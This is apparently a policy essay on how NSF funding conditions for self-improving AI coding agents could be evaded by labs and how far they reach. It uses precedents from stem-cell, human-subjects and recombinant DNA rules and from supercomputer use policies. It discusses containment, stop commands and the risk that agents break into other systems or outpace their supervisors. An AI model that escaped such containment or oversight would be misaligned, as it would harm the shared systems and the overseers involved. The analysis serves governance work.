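Universities have used separate funding to keep research outside federal conditions. From 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Some universities set up separate, privately funded laboratories for work on newer lines and kept federally funded equipment out of them. This was expensive because they had to buy duplicate microscopes and incubators. A computing lab could separate its work in an afternoon by opening a second account on the campus cluster and paying for it with gift money.

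The specimen condition applies when "award funds support running" the agent. If the grant pays the student who starts the runs, it arguably supports the runs even if a gift covers the commercial model's fees. But a student on a company fellowship could start the same runs, and the lab could then use the improved agent in its NSF project. NSF could close this gap by covering any run whose results the project uses, regardless of who pays. The lab could then escape the condition only by keeping those runs completely separate from its NSF project, which would make the project less useful.

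Moving the work to a company is harder for NSF to prevent. Many AI professors have part-time jobs at companies, and doctoral students often spend summers there as interns. A student could build an agent at the university, run it at a company from June to August and return with a paper. NSF's terms would not apply to the company unless it received part of the award.

NSF can't impose conditions on a foreign collaborator that pays for its own experiments, so it couldn't have imposed one on a team in Vancouver and Tokyo that took none of its money. NSF could refuse to fund the US half of a collaboration unless the foreign half accepted the same precautions. The US university would then be promising that its partner would follow them, which it could not easily check.

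NSF's condition still applies when a funded project runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, but there are fewer people who might notice a problem. A company that sells access to a model can see unusual requests and close the account, which nobody outside the university can do if the lab runs the model on its own machine. The MIT team worked with models small enough to run this way, the larger of which had about 7 billion weights. A lab can also change an open-weight model's weights, so the specimen's clause on retraining would matter most in labs where no outside company has any control.

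Few researchers would go to this trouble to avoid keeping a log. More would if NSF took months to approve a plan, so a strict condition could cover less research than a mild one.

### When a term covers more than the funded project

NSF could try to prevent evasion by applying a condition to research it does not fund. The rules on human subjects are a useful comparison because universities have had decades to work out which research those rules cover.

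Federal rules normally require a review board to approve a study that has some NSF support, even if a foundation pays for the rest. They usually don't require this for a study with no federal money, unless it tests something like a new drug. To receive federal support, a university signs an agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services promising to follow the rules. For years the agreement included a box that a university could tick to put all its human research under federal oversight, whoever paid for it. Many universities left the box blank because ticking it exposed privately funded studies to federal enforcement. In 2017 the government decided to drop the option.

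Most research universities still send all their human studies to the review board under their own policies, because journals expect evidence of approval and running two standards on one campus would be awkward. The federal rule ends up covering privately funded studies because universities had already set up an office to handle the federally funded ones. Most campuses have no comparable office for AI agents, so if a condition covered only NSF's own projects, universities would be less likely to apply it to their other research.

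An agency can also set funding conditions that cover research it doesn't fund. A university that takes any NIH money for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, has to follow NIH's safety guidelines in all such research on campus. The 2026 policy on dangerous biology calls only for reports of privately funded work. If a gift paid for the hypothetical lab's overnight runs, the first approach would apply the safety rules to them, while the second would call only for a report.

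| What the condition covers | Nearest precedent | Effect on runs paid for by a gift |
|---|---|---|
| Work that award funds support | The specimen condition | None |
| The whole project, whoever pays | Human-subjects rules | Covered if the runs are part of the NSF project |
| Reports of similar work across the university | The 2026 biology policy | The university reports the runs but need not contain them |
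| All similar work at the university | NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines | The university must contain the agent, as if NSF paid |

The widest version has the weakest legal basis. After the Supreme Court held in *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984) that a ban on sex discrimination covered only the federally funded program within a college, Congress had to pass a law in 1988 to extend the ban to whole institutions. NSF could copy NIH's approach without a new law, as long as the money at stake was not enough to make the condition coercive. A rule limited to universities that accept NSF money for self-improving agents would put little money at stake.

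It might also have little effect, because a university with one $600,000 grant and a dozen privately funded projects on such agents could decide that the grant wasn't worth the trouble. Covering the whole project, whoever pays for it, seems the best place to start. That would stop the lab from moving its riskiest runs to another account, and NSF would need to ask only about work it already has a reason to follow.

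### Public computers as a second lever

NSF also pays for computers, and the owners of those computers can set rules for users who have no NSF grant. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF has led as a pilot since January 2024, gives researchers and educators based in the United States access to computing power, data and models. AAU's *NSF Brief* (2026) estimates that NSF spends $700 million a year on AI researchers and infrastructure, and NAIRR is one of the main uses of that money. Applicants describe their project first, so someone can ask about an unusual experiment before it starts.

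NAIRR relies on machines that belong to supercomputing centers and companies, so researchers must follow the machine operator's rules as well as the pilot's. It is unclear whether any of the operators or the pilot has a rule written for agents that modify themselves. The rules at other NSF-funded facilities show what operators can require.

ACCESS, a program that allocates time on academic supercomputers, treats use of its services as agreement to its conditions. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy*, users must keep their identity and employer information up to date, and illegal activity will be reported to the authorities. The NAIRR Pilot runs its help desk on the same support system, but that doesn't mean its users have accepted ACCESS's terms.

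FABRIC is a national network that researchers use for computing experiments. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* applies to everyone who uses the network, on campus or remotely. A university's own policies can add to its terms but cannot weaken them, and the project can change the terms at any time. UCAR's *NWSC End User Agreement*, for a supercomputing center in Wyoming, bars any use unrelated to the purpose for which the user received access. The center's operator can amend the agreement without notice.

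An operator could therefore add a sentence on self-improving agents far faster than NSF could change its award terms. It could also enforce that sentence directly, since a center can close the account and stop the program the same night, while NSF would normally start with a letter.

The purpose rule may already help. If the hypothetical lab received time at the Wyoming center to test code on an isolated machine, letting the agent search other networks would arguably be a different use. But a lab that described its project as "research on self-improving coding agents" could fit almost any experiment within that purpose. The center would do better to ask what the agent can reach and who can stop it, much as the engineer in the VERITAS pilot will in Illinois.

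Many labs don't need public computers, however. An agent that rewrites its own code can run on a modest server if a commercial model does the heavy computing. Public machines matter more for agents that retrain themselves, because training takes much more computing power than running a program. Rules for public machines therefore work best on the research that most needs oversight, although a lab with a few good graphics processors can retrain a small model by itself. Strict rules would also push some users onto private machines, where no operator monitors their work.

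### Whether a small reach is worth having

The National Academies committee on responsible computing made the broadest case for acting anyway, because it addressed its advice to everyone who funds computing research. On that view, NSF is one funder among many, and its rule would be most valuable as a text for others to copy, as they did with the harassment term.

Recombinant DNA research is the best historical evidence that a funder's conditions can spread beyond the researchers it funds. When NIH issued its safety guidelines in 1976, they bound only its own grantees. The next year the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made them binding on all recombinant DNA work in the city. Companies elsewhere largely followed them voluntarily. But leading biologists had themselves asked for precautions, and companies wanted to reassure worried neighbors. AI researchers are more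 divided about the danger, and companies running AI agents on servers face no such pressure from neighbors.

Universities train future industry staff, which is another reason to set rules there. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, according to Stanford University's AI Index. A student who has tested a stop command every week for three years will probably find it strange to work without one. Whether the habit would last under commercial pressure is unknown, but a habit learned through regular practice under a professor who takes it seriously seems more likely to last than one taught in a course.

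The opposing argument is that NSF would burden the least dangerous people in the field. University associations have complained about paperwork for years. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of universities and federal agencies, researchers estimated that administrative requirements took up 44 percent of the time they had for federally funded research. In 2024, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed a California bill on large AI models partly because she thought it would damage academic work that depends on open models. The law California passed in 2025 covers only developers that train models with far more computing than a university can afford.

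Academic agents are much less likely than a large company's to outpace the people supervising them, because most can't improve the model they run on. But a university lab is not obviously safer when the risk is an agent breaking into other systems. Its agent may use the same commercial model as a company's, on a cluster shared with a hospital or a payroll office, with one student in charge. Containing the agent and naming a person who can stop the run address that risk directly and take a lab a few days at most. Requiring prior approval for retraining would burden labs more and wouldn't affect the largest developers, so NSF's limited reach is a stronger reason to drop that condition than the others.

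Having the Defense Department adopt the same condition could extend its reach more than any redrafting by NSF. Together the two agencies paid for 79 percent of federally funded academic computer science research in fiscal 2024, and 52 percent of such research from all funding sources. If both used the same condition, a lab could not avoid it by switching between its two likeliest federal sponsors. But the Defense Department has its own rules and reasons for funding autonomous systems, and it might not want civilian terms on that work. NSF could more easily start by asking teams in AI Forge, which the two agencies already run together, to contain the AI agents they test.
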